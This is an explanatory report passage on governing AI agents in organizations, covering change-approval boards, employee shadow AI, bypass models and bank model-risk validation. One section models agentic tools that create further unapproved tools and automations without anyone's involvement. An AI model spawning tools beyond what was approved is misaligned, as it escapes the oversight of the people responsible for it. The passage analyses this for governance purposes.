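DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, about a quarter of them at companies with 10,000 or more employees. It measured delivery performance in four ways: how often a team releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how long the team takes to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes degrade the service and need a fix. Respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

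DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It hypothesized that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that larger batches are riskier. Its survey data supported this. The same could happen with AI agents. If each request takes a month, the finance team might combine a new model, a new tool and a higher payment limit in one application, making it harder to tell which one caused a later problem.

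The survey also found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. Clarifying the approval process may therefore be an easier improvement than abolishing the board.

These results are weaker evidence against boards than they first appear. The 2.6 figure partly reflects the definition of performance, because one of the four measures is the time a change takes to reach users, which a board directly lengthens. Only 12% of the sample, about 120 people, were low performers, and the link between approvals and performance was statistically weaker than most of the others in DORA's model. The finding about failed changes does not depend on the definition of performance, but respondents reported their failure rates in broad bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 6% would not have changed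 their answer.

It's also hard to tell what caused what. DORA surveyed people at one point in time, and it notes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Poor performance may therefore have led some firms to set up approval boards. DORA argues that adding approvals makes matters worse, but establishing that would require following firms before and after they added them. Company size could also explain some of the association, since organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. DORA thinks heavy processes are one reason, but large firms also tend to have older, more entangled systems. DORA recruited respondents by asking people to pass the survey on, so respondents probably knew more than most people about the methods DORA favors.

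The fast-food chain Wendy's provides a before-and-after case. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference presentation, describes how the company worked with Google Cloud to streamline its change board after deciding that the board was the main obstacle to releasing software. Wendy's reported faster and better releases. But companies seldom give conference talks about reforms that failed, and Wendy's had no comparison group.

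A more basic difficulty in applying DORA's findings to AI agents is that software teams can often undo a bad change. The best performers in the 2019 survey typically restored service in less than an hour. Restoring last week's version of an accounts-payable agent won't bring back money it has sent to a criminal. A brief outage and a disaster also count equally in the failure rate, so a board that prevented one ruinous change in a thousand could look worthless by that measure. The findings carry over best to small changes in agents whose actions are easy to reverse, and poorly to the first decision to let an agent move money.

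Supporters of change boards say the problem is sending them every change. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was strongly correlated with better service availability. Sending every change to a board, however, did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates, which agrees with DORA's result. The first correlation is hard to interpret, because a firm may consider its change management effective simply because its services rarely go down.

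Boards can also work much faster than many do. Continuous Delivery (2010) points out that ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, allowed boards to approve changes electronically and didn't require every member to approve each one. If a board agrees in advance who must authorize a type of change and what they need to know, approval can take seconds.

DORA's current guidance also recommends additional scrutiny for high-risk changes, so the two sides mostly disagree about who should provide it. The survey evidence doesn't settle who should. The 2018 analysis found no relationship between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes, whereas the 2019 survey found worse performance when outsiders approved "significant" changes. Respondents may have counted many routine changes as significant.

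### When AI multiplies the work

DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that 90% used AI at work. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that companies delivered more software as a result, but often with less stability where their engineering foundations were weak. In *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA warns that testing and change approval must expand to handle the extra code, which otherwise piles up waiting for manual security reviews. This is the queue described at the start of the section, with more code arriving and the same capacity to review it.

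*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had slightly more than doubled. If reviewers had previously used half their available reviewing time, and each review still took as long, they would now have slightly more work than time to do it.

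People reviewed more changes in total, but the company coped mostly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

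The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the lighter review did no immediate damage, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. According to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), quality fell at every later stage as companies used more AI, but Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work. The company He and colleagues studied was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools, so volume may increase less elsewhere.

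These reviewers were mostly colleagues of the people writing the code, so peer review, which DORA recommends, can run short of time just as a board can. A board under that pressure tends to build up a visible backlog, but busy colleagues may approve changes without reading them closely. A firm that moves agent approvals from a board to its teams could therefore see waiting times fall only because the reviews are less careful. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for how many of the remaining changes people review and how thoroughly.

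## What people do when they go round the process

A team that tires of waiting for approval can start using its agent without it. Researchers call this shadow AI, a form of shadow IT, which is any technology that employees use without the organization's approval. The bypass rate is the share of agents that people use without the required approval. If the rate is high enough, a firm with a strict board can end up running more harmful agents than a firm with a lenient review that everyone follows.

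### Why employees avoid approval

Slow approval is one cause of shadow IT, but perhaps not the main one. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic works published between January 2000 and August 2018. Official systems that didn't do what users needed came up as a cause in 41% of them, as did poor understanding between the IT department and the rest of the business. Employees' drive to perform well, together with the example of their colleagues, came up in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%.

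These percentages are the share of works that discussed each cause, which may differ from how much shadow IT the cause produced, and 22 of the works contained no data. The causes also overlap. For example, one complaint in the review is that IT departments demand extensive documentation even for small pilot projects, which both slows a project down and shows a poor grasp of what it needs. A board would probably hear the same complaint if it used the same form for an agent that drafts meeting notes and one that pays suppliers. But even a very fast board has to refuse some proposals, and a team that badly wants its agent may then go ahead anyway.

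Some employees who go round the process don't know they are breaking a rule, and some organizations have no rule against it. Klotz and colleagues cite one study in which 80% of the employees who violated IT standards were unaware of it, and another in which four of nine organizations had no policy that covered shadow IT. A clear policy might be enough to change the behavior of people who don't know the rules, but it would have less effect on people who break them deliberately.

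For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees to report their stress and their compliance with cybersecurity policies over ten workdays. Of these employees, 67% failed to comply fully at least once, and the average failure rate was one in every 20 tasks. In 85% of the cases where people knowingly broke a rule, they did it to do their job better, to get something they needed or to help others get work done. In 3%, they reported wanting to cause harm.

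People in the study broke more rules on stressful days and when they expected compliance to take up their time or make them feel constantly monitored. A firm that responds to rule-breaking by monitoring staff more closely could so cause more of it. The employees reported their own behavior during the pandemic, and some may not have admitted to malice. The policies covered cybersecurity in general rather than AI agents, but a finance team that launches an invoice agent before it is approved probably has similar motives.

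People can also persuade themselves that they have earned an exception. In *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) surveyed employees at four organizations. They found that the "metaphor of the ledger", the idea that past good conduct makes up for a present violation, predicted both intention to use shadow IT and actual use. For example, a manager who has closed the accounts on time all year might feel entitled to skip one form.

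Habits differ between departments too. Binghamton University's *Some employees more likely to adhere to information security policies than others* describes research in which subcultures within an organization influenced whether employees violated its security policies. The researchers recommended working with employees to fit the rules to their jobs. A company could therefore have a low average bypass rate even if nobody in one department asks for approval.

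### What happens to unapproved systems

Unapproved technology often does useful work. In the review by Klotz and colleagues, productivity gains came up in 33% of the works and innovation in 25%. Security or privacy risks also came up in 33%, poor integration and inconsistent data in 28%, loss of control in 22%, and dependence on the few people who had built a system in 15%. If a clerk builds an agent to match invoices and then leaves, the finance department may have no one who can repair it or who knows which supplier files it changes.

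The people who benefit from a system may also worry less about its risks. The review cites interviews in which all ten IT managers mentioned security threats but only four of ten business managers did. This fits the earlier argument that a team judging its own agent may give too little weight to harm to others. However, IT managers also have a professional reason to stress security.

Organizations judge some unapproved systems worth keeping. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) draws on 35 interviews to trace what happened to 27 shadow systems after they were discovered by organizations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. The organizations kept 12 of the systems, with the IT department taking over 4 and the business unit keeping control of 8. They replaced another 11 and shut down the remaining 4 without a replacement.

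Quality had a lot to do with which systems survived. All 15 of the systems that the organizations shut down or replaced had technical weaknesses, and 14 also had what Fürstenau and colleagues call social deficiencies, such as dependence on one person or an unreliable supplier. A recycling company, for instance, dropped its trucks' navigation system after the platform became outdated and the software supplier went bankrupt. Only 2 of the 12 surviving systems had technical weaknesses, and none had social ones. One surviving system was a technology company's tool for simulating airflow, which central IT simply added to its register.

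Of the 27 systems, 23 also supported a task that was important to the organization. At a large telecommunications company, a remote unit improvised its own internet telephone service because central support took several days to respond. The company later replaced the service, but the unit had been right that it needed something faster.

The interviewers asked about cases that people considered critical or revealing, so these proportions can't predict what happens to a typical shadow system. The study also couldn't cover systems that nobody had discovered. Still, it gives a firm a reason to assess an unapproved agent before shutting it down, unless the agent is doing serious harm. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, likewise recommends managing and using shadow IT instead of trying to eliminate it.

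### How common shadow AI is

Surveys find a lot of shadow AI, but they measure different things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Neither behavior necessarily involves an unapproved tool. An employee could break a policy by pasting customer records into an approved chatbot, or hide an acceptable use for fear of looking lazy.

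In the same survey, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Among these users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. But a public tool counts as shadow AI only if the employer hasn't approved it.

Other surveys asked about approval more directly. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees said they had used AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used. Okta, which sells software for managing access, also found that company policies were unclear, so some of the 52% may have had no rule to follow. The same caveat applies to an older Salesforce survey of more than 14,000 workers, *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work*, which reported widespread unapproved use when many businesses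 had no clear policy.

*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, reporting that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools their employers had banned. Chatbots probably account for much of this use, as they do in most surveys of employees. An employee who secretly asks a chatbot to improve an email takes a much smaller risk than one who gives an unapproved agent access to the payment system.

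*79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (Kutch, 2026) describes a survey that Zapier commissioned in May 2026. It covered 548 directors, vice presidents and top executives at American companies that had at least 500 employees and used AI in core work. Of these, 52% said employees bypassing governance to deploy or change AI workflows faster was a widespread problem, and another 27% said it was a problem in specific teams. An AI workflow may follow fixed steps, so these answers may not all concern agents.

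The 79% is the share of executives who think bypass happens at their company. If one team in a hundred bypassed the rules at every company, fully informed executives might all say that it happened in specific teams, even though only about 1% of teams did it. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, the figure was 64%. Larger companies have more teams that could break the rules, so one would expect a higher figure there if executives could see everything. Kutch suspects that executives at the largest companies know less about what their employees do, but better controls could also explain the difference.

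The second survey, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, covered 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Of the companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% of respondents acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes this as the organization itself bypassing its processes, so senior managers may have known about the exception or ordered it.

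A board can do little to stop teams from bypassing it if its superiors encourage them to. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. In the Zapier survey, 41% of executives said their company's main approach was to move fast and refine governance along the way, even at some risk to compliance. A team at such a company may reasonably conclude that its managers care more about meeting deadlines than about getting approval.

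None of these surveys measures the bypass rate. To measure it, a firm would need to know how many agents it was running and how many had been approved, but 26% of EY's respondents said they couldn't detect unauthorized agents. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, half of which had at least one connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to tools and data. The vendor found that some of these connectors were missing from the companies' central inventories. It also estimated that security teams saw about a third of their organizations' AI, but the estimate came from customers who had bought its discovery software, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

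### How bypass can undo a strict board

Suppose a firm's teams propose 100 agents, 80 good and 20 bad. A strict central board would approve 64 good agents and 4 bad ones. A laxer review within the teams would approve 76 good agents and 8 bad ones. If everyone follows the process, the board lets through half as many bad agents as the teams would.

Suppose that a share b of teams go round the board and launch their agents without review, and that teams with bad agents are as likely to do this as teams with good ones. The board approves a fifth of the bad agents it sees, and all the bad agents it doesn't see go into use. The number of bad agents running is therefore 4(1 − b) + 20b = 4 + 16b. If 30% of teams bypass the board, 8.8 bad agents run, compared with 8 under the team review. The two processes let through the same number if 25% of teams bypass the board.

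Bypassing the board also puts into use some good agents that it would have refused, so 64 + 16b good agents run in total. As before, L is the harm from a bad agent relative to the benefit of a good one.

| Bypass rate | Good agents running | Bad agents running | Board beats team review if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 65.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 67.2 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 25% | 68 | 8 | Never |
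| 30% | 68.8 | 8.8 | Never |

At a bypass rate of 20%, the board still results in 0.8 fewer bad agents running than the team review does, but also 8.8 fewer good ones. The board is therefore better only if a bad agent does more than 11 times as much harm as a good one does good. Between 25% and 75%, more good agents and fewer bad ones run under the team review. Above 75%, slightly more good agents run under the board, but so do many more bad ones.

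The break-even rate depends on how carefully teams check the agents they launch without permission. If they launched only 12 of the 20 bad agents, the break-even rate would rise to 50%. If they screened their agents as well as the official team review, fewer bad agents would launch under the board than under team review at any bypass rate below 100%.

An unregistered agent may also run longer before anyone notices a problem. If a bad agent outside the process did twice as much harm as one the board had approved by mistake, the break-even bypass rate would fall to about 11%. Teams could also ignore the lighter review. If 10% did, 9.2 bad agents would run under that system, and the board would do worse only if its own bypass rate exceeded 32.5%.

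The average bypass rate can also mislead, because teams with bad agents have more reason to avoid scrutiny. If 25% of those teams and 10% of the teams with good agents bypassed the board, the overall rate would be 13%, but the number of bad agents running would already be 8.

Making a board stricter can therefore increase the number of bad agents in use. Suppose a board with a bypass rate of 10% adds a stage of review, which cuts its approvals from 4 to 2 of every 20 bad agents it reviews. If the extra delay pushes the bypass rate to 25%, the number of bad agents running rises from 5.6 to 6.5 out of every 20 built. The board's own records would show an improvement, since it would be approving fewer bad agents.

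All this assumes that reviews catch real problems. Neely reports that formal assurance reviews found problems at 92% of the organizations in EY's survey that used them, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The figure doesn't distinguish serious dangers from missing paperwork, but it is some evidence that teams who skip a review miss useful criticism.

### Unapproved tools that create more tools

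Employees have to find or build ordinary shadow IT themselves, but an AI agent can write scripts, schedule automated tasks and set up connections to other systems. It may also create other agents. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show how this could make shadow IT grow without limit.

They start with ordinary shadow IT. Let S be the number of unapproved tools and A the number of employees who acquire them. Each of these employees adds κ tools a month on average, and a share δ of the existing tools disappears each month because the firm removes them or the users abandon them. Next month's total is then:

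S(t + 1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + κA(t)

If all N employees eventually acquire such tools, the total levels off at κN/δ, where additions balance removals.

With agents, each user creates tools at a higher rate, ρ. A fraction φ of the unapproved tools are also agentic, and each of those creates σ new ones a month without a person's involvement. If X is the number of unapproved tools, next month's total is:

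X(t + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

The total levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ) if σφ, the rate at which existing tools produce more, is smaller than δ, the rate at which tools disappear. If σφ is larger, the total grows exponentially, however few employees the firm has. For example, if a quarter of the firm's unapproved tools are agentic and the firm loses 5% of all its unapproved tools each month, the total grows exponentially once each agentic tool produces more than one new tool every five months.

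In one of the paper's illustrations, existing tools produce new ones equal to 10% of the total each month, while only 5% disappear. In the long run, the total grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. Raising the removal rate to 15% stops the growth, but the firm still ends up with ten unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level without agents. To reduce the total further, the firm would also have to limit how many tools people and agents create.

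Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves, and they don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic tools create others by themselves. In the nearest data they cite, tools that change something, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use in a little over a year. Agents were taking more actions, but these could be anything from sending an email to editing a file. The model also leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks, which would eventually slow any exponential growth.

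People probably abandon many small scripts within days, so δ is probably high. The model also gives every tool equal weight, although a thousand scripts that rename files may matter less than one that changes suppliers' bank details. The model's most practical lesson for approval is that someone should decide whether an agent may create other tools and, if so, who must approve them. Otherwise, an approved accounts-payable agent that sets up new automations could add to the firm's shadow AI without anyone breaking a rule.

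### Bans, amnesties and approved alternatives

There is little evidence on how to reduce unapproved use. Udinmwen's figure of 66% shows that many people ignore bans on AI tools, but it doesn't show how many would have used the tools without a ban. If bans had reduced use from 90% to 66%, they would have been quite effective. Canale and Soulis cite a model of employees bringing their own AI to work in which a ban left the risk close to its original level. Like their own model, it depends on its assumptions and doesn't test what happened when a firm introduced a ban.

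In research on older technology, Klotz and colleagues also conclude that a complete ban on shadow IT seems unreasonable, because it would sacrifice its benefits and harm motivation and innovation. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, where a strict ban may be sensible. A ban on unapproved agents that can release payments would fit this exception. It would also be easier to enforce than a ban on every chatbot, because the firm controls access to the payment system.

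Training may help people who don't know the rules, but knowing about a risk doesn't always change behavior. The review cites research suggesting that greater awareness of the risks of shadow IT might not reduce it. The findings of Posey and Shoss suggest the same about deliberate violations, since an employee who breaks a rule to finish urgent work may already understand it.

Giving employees an approved alternative seems more promising, since many works in the review attribute shadow systems to the shortcomings of official ones. But the review also cites a study in which users and non-users of shadow systems found the official system equally useful, and the researchers doubted that improving it would stop people from using others. This isn't conclusive, because they didn't improve a system and measure the effect. Also, two people can find the official system equally useful when only one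 of them has a task it can't do.

The global survey also suggests that approved tools don't completely replace public ones, since at least 12% of the employees who used AI for work used both kinds. An approved tool can't replace much use of public tools if employees can't easily get access to it, which was the problem with FinCo's internal chat tool.

Amnesties for using unapproved tools have advocates but little evidence behind them. ITPI's *Stop Shadow IT Risks with Evidence-Based Governance Logic* recommends a 30-day period in which employees can disclose the tools they use without punishment, and an approval process that takes 48 hours instead of 48 days. It argues that threats of discipline make employees hide shadow IT more, but gives no figures on how many tools an amnesty uncovers or whether employees bypass approval less often afterward.

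Employees may hesitate to disclose an agent even if they believe the promise. Organizations shut down or replaced 15 of the 27 systems that Fürstenau and colleagues studied, so a team that discloses a useful tool risks losing it. A firm could encourage disclosure by letting a team keep a low-risk agent while the board reviews it, though an agent that can move money would need tighter limits during the review. The firm could also involve an agent's creator in any replacement. When one IT services company in the study replaced an unofficial database, it involved the employee who had built it, and he willingly contributed his knowledge to the new system.

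A company can also notify people who use unapproved agents without blocking them. Canale and Soulis built software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers and shows the user a notice to acknowledge. They argue that blocking agents without being able to see them only pushes employees to use them through less visible channels. Their experiment tested whether the software could find agents, not whether employees change their behavior after seeing the notice.

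A firm could test these remedies by offering a faster approval process or a new approved agent to half of its departments, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. It could then compare the number of unapproved agents it finds in each group, using the same search methods in both, and ask employees anonymously about their use. An amnesty needs particular care, because a successful one will at first raise the number of known unapproved agents.

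## Independent validation of models in banks

Banks began checking their quantitative models long before AI agents existed, and large banks usually give the job to people outside the team that built the model. Bankers use the term model risk management for the way a bank inventories, tests, approves and monitors its models. These models turn data into estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. They are easier to check than agents because they don't act on their estimates.

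### One model's path through a bank

Suppose a bank's lending division wants a model to estimate a small business's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, sets out the steps of a sound process.

The developer starts with a written purpose, then chooses the data and the method. Testing might use records from borrowers left out of the training data and from years after that data ends. The loan officers who will use the model also comment on it. One may know, for instance, that a profitable ski shop looks nearly bankrupt every September.

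The bank enters the model in its inventory, which resembles an agent register. The inventory should give the bank enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. If six models rely on the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast will make all six wrong, and the separate teams that own them may not know they share it.

Next, the bank decides how material the model is. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material. The small-business model affects $1 billion of loans, so it gets a full validation.

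Validators who didn't build the model then examine its concept, and might ask why the developer used data only from years without a recession. They also examine its results by comparing predictions with what happened to past borrowers. Suppose the model predicted a 2% default rate for 5,000 businesses, or 100 defaults, and 150 defaulted. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, so chance could hardly explain the other 50. But businesses tend to default together in a bad economy, so the validators have to work out whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual. With loans of $200,000 each and a loss of 40% on each default, the 50 extra defaults would cost the bank $4 million that it hadn't allowed for in its interest rates.

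The bank might then approve the model with limits, for example only for loans below $500,000, and not for loans to farms because the developer had data on very few farms. After launch, the bank regularly compares the model's predictions with actual defaults. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model. If the credit card division wants to use the same model, the bank should analyze the new use before allowing it.

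Bank validation is much more intensive than any review a monthly committee could give. Validators may spend weeks with the data, while a committee member may have an hour with an application form. Evidence about bank validation therefore applies best to agents that specialists review about as closely.

### Effective challenge

Regulators expect validators to provide "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator who lacks expertise won't notice that the data are unsuitable. One whose bonus depends on the volume of lending may notice and keep quiet. A junior validator may write an excellent report that the head of lending ignores. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a validator may have formal authority over the model but no real authority.

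Large banks usually divide responsibility for models among three groups. The business unit owns the model and is responsible for how its staff use it. The risk function, which reports separately, validates the model and can object to it. Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. The Federal Reserve and other regulators say auditors generally shouldn't repeat the validation.

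Independent validation in banks combines central and distributed approval. A business unit decides it wants a model and builds it, a central department usually sets the rules and keeps the inventory, and the unit can't launch an important model on its own judgment. Separating validation from development reduces the bias of teams that judge their own projects, although validators may be too cautious for the same reason that a central board may be.

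### The guidance of 2011 and its replacement

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that bankers know by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. US banks followed it for fifteen years, until the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026.

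| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Intended users | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Possible if data are too scarce to validate first | Also possible in other cases, such as an urgent business need |
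| Independence | Separate reporting lines may help, but actions and outcomes matter more | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

Although the treatment of independence changed, both versions let a bank organize validation in different ways and expect validators to be independent enough to stay objective. Having only the lending team test its own model wouldn't meet either standard. But a bank could place validators in each division, or have the credit card division's experts check the lending division's model. Independent review doesn't have to come from one central body, which matters for a firm that wants a second opinion on its agents without a long wait for a board.

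A bank can reduce delay by allowing a model to be used before validation is complete. It should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The lending division might use its new model for one application in twenty while the validators finish. Similarly, a bank might let an AI agent propose payments that a clerk releases. The risk is that the temporary arrangement becomes permanent because nobody has a strong reason to finish the review.

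Neither version is legally binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the new guidance, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The bulletin also notes that in 2025 the OCC told small community banks they didn't have to validate their models every year, presumably because some banks or examiners had thought they did.

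The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it was "novel and rapidly evolving". They said a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls on anything the guidance does not cover, and they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. A bank could therefore have detailed guidance for a formula that estimates defaults but no comparable guidance for an agent that can move customers' money.

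### What the OCC tells its examiners about agents

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title follows a recent executive order, and the term covers what US law had called artificial intelligence, including fairly simple systems. The framework guides bank examiners and creates no new duties for banks.

Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the possible harm from an agent increases. The OCC tells examiners that a bank may classify an agent by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how much decision-making people have handed over to it) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Yet the simple agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2,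 which excludes software that follows fixed rules.

The OCC also offers an illustrative scheme with four risk tiers. According to the law firm Nutter (2026), Tier 1, "critical", includes an autonomous payment agent and real-time credit decisions, while Tier 4, "low", includes internal productivity tools and general questions from employees. A bank's own accounts-payable agent would probably be in Tier 1 if it released payments by itself. A lower tier might be reasonable if it only proposed payments to a clerk, because people would keep more of the decision.

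Whether a clerk's approval counts as human oversight depends on whether the clerk really reviews the payments. The OCC warns that approval should be more than a nominal click, and that high volumes or bulk approvals can make reviews worse. A clerk approving 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. The bank could record this on a form as human oversight even though the agent would be making most of the decisions.

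Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank might consider, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, how wide the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on it. The bank could classify each use before launch and again after a material change, and require approval at several stages of an agent's life. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in. Having a human on the loop is of little use for a payment that goes through before a person can read the alert.

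The framework doesn't require any particular body to approve agents, so a bank could use either central or federated approval. It also sets no minimum number of validators and no deadline for their decisions. Nutter still expects the framework to indicate what examiners will ask about. A bank with no list of its agents could find an examination awkward even though it has broken no rule.

Britain and Canada set the scope of their model risk rules differently. In May 2023, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, a set of principles for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles call for independent validation and for a named senior manager responsible for model risk across the bank. They don't exclude AI. Canada's Guideline E-23, which the country's financial regulator completed in September 2025, explicitly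 counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. It is due to take effect in May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. An agent that scores loan applicants could therefore be covered by model risk rules in Toronto but not in New York. A regulator would still have to decide how those rules apply to an agent that mainly takes actions.

### Whether validation reduces losses

No published study appears to show that central validation of models reduces a bank's losses. Such a study would be difficult because most large US banks have had validators since at least 2011, leaving no obvious comparison group, and because a bank seldom learns how much it would have lost by using a model it rejected.

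The closest favorable evidence concerns risk departments as a whole and doesn't isolate the work of model validators. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. That supports giving risk managers independence and standing, but cautious banks may have chosen both stronger risk departments and safer loans.

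Research on German banks is less encouraging. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that the models banks used to calculate their capital requirements systematically predicted fewer defaults than occurred. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk was underestimated, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. A lower estimate let a bank hold less capital, so the whole bank had a reason to prefer it. Moving approval from the lending division to headquarters does little to correct this bias, because headquarters has the same incentive.

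Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of models of this kind at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 findings. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold, by about €275 billion. Banks had to validate these models internally, so their validators had either missed the problems, accepted them or applied a different standard. Some findings may have concerned documentation, but poor documentation alone would not explain an increase that large.

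There is even less public evidence on how long validation takes. Banks know how many validators they employ, how many reviews are overdue and how often a review changes a model, but they don't regularly publish comparable figures. The number of findings is a poor substitute, because a high count could reflect good validators or poor developers. More useful figures would be the typical time from submission to decision at each level of materiality, and the number of models that had to change before validators would accept them.

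### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how an independent review can take place and still fail. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, had a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. One of the office's London traders held positions so big that other traders called him the "London Whale". In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported losses of at least $6.2 billion.

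The office measured its risk partly with a model of value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. In January 2012 the portfolio's VaR was so high that the whole bank exceeded its limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the office back within its limit without it having sold anything. The face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

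JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was outside the investment office, approved the new model. The bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found that the office had pressed the group to hurry. It found some evidence that the group had sped up its review as a result, and the group may have been more willing to overlook flaws in how the model operated. The developer had never built a VaR model and hadn't received the help he asked for. The reviewers required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual losses, and didn't examine the results closely enough.

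Better back-testing can detect a large error of this kind. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed a VaR estimate half the correct size on about 20% of days instead of 5%, or about four days instead of one in a month of 21 trading days. But part of the fall from $132 million was intentional, because the office thought the old model overstated its risk.

Employees ran the calculation by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It couldn't determine when the error first appeared or how much it lowered the VaR.

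If someone introduced the error after approval, even a thorough review in January couldn't have found it. The reviewers did note, however, that the manual process was prone to error, and they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The task force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers later checked whether it had.

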